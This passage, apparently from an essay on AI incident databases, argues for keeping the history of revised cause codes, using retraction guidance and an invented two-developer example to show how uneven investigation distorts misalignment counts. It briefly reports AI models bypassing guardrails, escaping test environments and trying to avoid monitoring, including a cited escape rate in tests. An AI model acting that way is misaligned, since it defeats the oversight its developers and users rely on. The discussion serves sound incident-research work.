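NISO says that unclear and inconsistent labels may contribute to the continued use of retracted work, and it criticises publishers that delete a paper's metadata instead of updating it. It wants both people and software to be able to recognise a paper's status, and it wants that status passed on to other services that list the paper. An incident database could follow this advice by exporting each old code with its status, the date it stopped being current and the code that replaced it. Someone could still remove this information, but only by deliberately deleting those columns.

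Retracting a paper warns readers not to rely on its findings, but a replaced cause code such as "software malfunction" may have been a fair reading of the evidence available when it was assigned. The mark on an old code should therefore include the reason for the change, so that readers can tell whether new evidence superseded the code or the coder made a mistake.

Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes comparable distinctions. A journal corrects a small error that leaves the conclusions intact, and retracts a paper when clear evidence shows its findings are unreliable. It can publish an *expression of concern* when there are credible concerns but the evidence is inconclusive, or when an investigation is still going on. Anthropic's preliminary finding of 31 August would have justified a similar step for a code based on the company's July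 account, such as marking the code as under review.

The same guidance allows journals to retract a systematic review if its conclusions rely on papers that other journals have corrected or retracted. A study that counts incident causes can similarly rely on codes that are later revised. If the database keeps both the old and the new codes, researchers can replace the old codes with the new ones and check whether the study's conclusions still hold.

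NISO's grounds for removal also suggest how to treat the IT officer. The database could remove the officer's name and the quoted accusation from its public history, and keep the code and dates. If the library had only one IT officer, readers might still be able to identify them. Editors should then hide the code as well, and leave a dated note that they withdrew a code for privacy reasons.

### An example with two developers

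An invented example shows how much a count of misalignment codes can penalise the developer that investigates more. Developers A and B each have 100 recorded incidents, including 20 that involve misalignment. Coders working from press reports identify five of the 20 for each developer, spread evenly across the incidents, and never apply the code wrongly. A full investigation of an incident always identifies misalignment if it is present.

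A publishes investigations of 60 incidents chosen at random, and B does the same for 20. Editors then update the codes:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents that really involve misalignment | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents with a published investigation | 60 | 20 |
| Misalignment found by those investigations | 12 | 4 |
| Misalignment caught by press coding in the other incidents | 2 | 4 |
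| Revised count | 14 | 8 |
| Original press-era count | 5 | 5 |

A now appears to have 75% more misaligned incidents than B, although the true numbers are equal. The editors' changes were all correct, and the difference comes entirely from A having investigated three times as many incidents.

A field recording how deeply each incident was investigated would let an analyst avoid this mistake. Its values could be as simple as "press only", "developer's account" and "independent investigation", or they could be the grades used for self-reports. The analyst would then compare only the investigated incidents and find misalignment in 12 of A's 60 and 4 of B's 20, or 20% for each.

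The depth field matters most in this example, but the press-era codes help in two ways. They let readers compare all 100 incidents for each developer on the same kind of evidence, which gives five misaligned cases each. They also show how much press coding misses. Among the investigated incidents, press coders had caught three of A's 12 misaligned cases and one of B's four, or 25% in both groups. If they caught 25% everywhere, the five cases they found for each developer imply a total of 20 each, which is the true number in this example.

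In real data, the number of misaligned incidents among B's 20 would vary around four, even if B chose the 20 at random. It would be between two and six about 89% of the time, so B's measured rate could easily be 10% or 30%. An analyst with so few investigations should report a range.

B might also choose incidents selectively. Suppose it investigates 20 that it already knows to be harmless. The rate among investigated incidents would then be 20% for A and zero for B, and an analyst could not tell from those figures whether B was safer or more selective. The press-era codes would be only weak evidence of selection. The 20 would include none of the five cases that the press caught, but a random choice would also miss all five about 32% of the time.

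The old codes also cannot correct for uneven press coverage. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. If journalists examined A's incidents more closely than B's, coders might catch ten of A's misaligned cases and five of B's. The counts from press reports would then be misleading too, and no field in the database would show this.

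The example also assumes that a full investigation finds everything, but Anthropic's first review missed an entire incident. Even perfect counts would not show which developer's models were safer, because one company's models might do a hundred times as much work as the other's. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, meaning how much people use each system.

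### How few incidents may get a public account

A developer that published investigations of even 20% of its incidents might be unusually open. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 26 September) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, a model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. Many were not yet public, and the total could grow well beyond that.

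Even 20,000 would be nearly 15 times the number of incidents in the AIID in March 2026, but the two figures count different things. According to Mills, some of the testing deliberately tried to make models misbehave. The total included unsuccessful attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm. The AIID would probably exclude most of them. The total also comes from unnamed sources, who gave no breakdown.

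If only one in a hundred of 20,000 incidents was serious enough for a public database, there would be 200 serious cases. By late September, Anthropic had published detailed findings on four incidents, and OpenAI's long August report dealt mainly with one attack, so detailed accounts would exist for only a few percent of the serious cases. The real proportion could be higher or lower, since nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents would qualify.

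Companies sometimes disclose this behaviour as a rate instead. Mills cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's test results. According to the card, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. This rate is useful for judging the model, but an editor cannot attach it to a particular incident or use it to revise a cause code.

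Legal risk gives companies a reason to publish little. McGregor, who founded the AIID, notes that a company's written account of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit, because courts can order the company to hand it over. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer while leaving outsiders no better informed about causes. He writes that companies and governments have not shared incident data as widely as he had hoped.

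For most recorded incidents, then, the code assigned from press reports may be the only one they ever get. The best way to test how reliable these codes are is to compare them with the findings of good investigations in the few incidents that have both. The test is imperfect because companies are more likely to publish investigations of incidents that are serious or already in the news. But editors can't make the comparison if they have overwritten the early codes in those records.

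### Three policies for old codes

A database has three main options. It can overwrite old codes, keep them all and display them all, or keep them all and display only the current one:

| | Overwrite | Keep and display all | Keep all, display the current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a casual reader sees | The latest code | Every code ever assigned | The latest code and a note that it changed |
| Repeating an old study | Only with a saved copy of the data | Possible | Possible, by choosing an as-of date |
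| Measuring early errors | Only by comparing saved copies | Possible | Possible |
| Risk that somebody copies a stale code | Low, except from old downloads | High | Fairly low |
| Harm from a withdrawn accusation | Lowest | Highest | Lower, but still present in the history |
| Work for editors | Least | Moderate, with no current code to choose | Most, with both a history and a current code to maintain |

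Overwriting the original codes is a poor choice for the AIID, which Paeth and colleagues describe as supporting further research as well as public education. It is reasonable for a site meant only to give the public the latest explanation.

The one advantage of displaying every code is that editors do not have to decide who is right, which matters when a developer and an independent investigator disagree and the evidence favours neither. But most old codes are not currently in dispute. Showing the library director's guess as prominently as the developer's findings would make the record harder to understand, and would harm the IT officer most if the newspaper was wrong.

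Keeping every code and displaying the current one seems best for a public incident database. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis does something similar with economic data. Most people use FRED, which shows current figures, and those who need an earlier figure can find it in ALFRED. An incident can have more than one current code. The record of the Mythos 5 intrusion, for example, would display both "operational failure" and "misalignment".

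The main objection to this policy is that it gives editors a lot of influence. Few readers will open the history, so a wrong decision about the current code would mislead nearly everyone. Requiring a second editor to approve each change reduces this risk, as does putting a visible note beside the code. The note on the library's record might read: "Changed on 12 May 2026 after the developer published its investigation." The note should link to the earlier code but need not repeat it. Leaving it out would matter a good deal to the IT officer if the earlier code had been "misuse".

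Downloads should work the same way as the website. The standard file could contain each incident's current codes and depth of investigation, and a separate file could contain the full history. A journalist who wants a quick count would then get the current codes, and a researcher comparing developers would also have the old ones.
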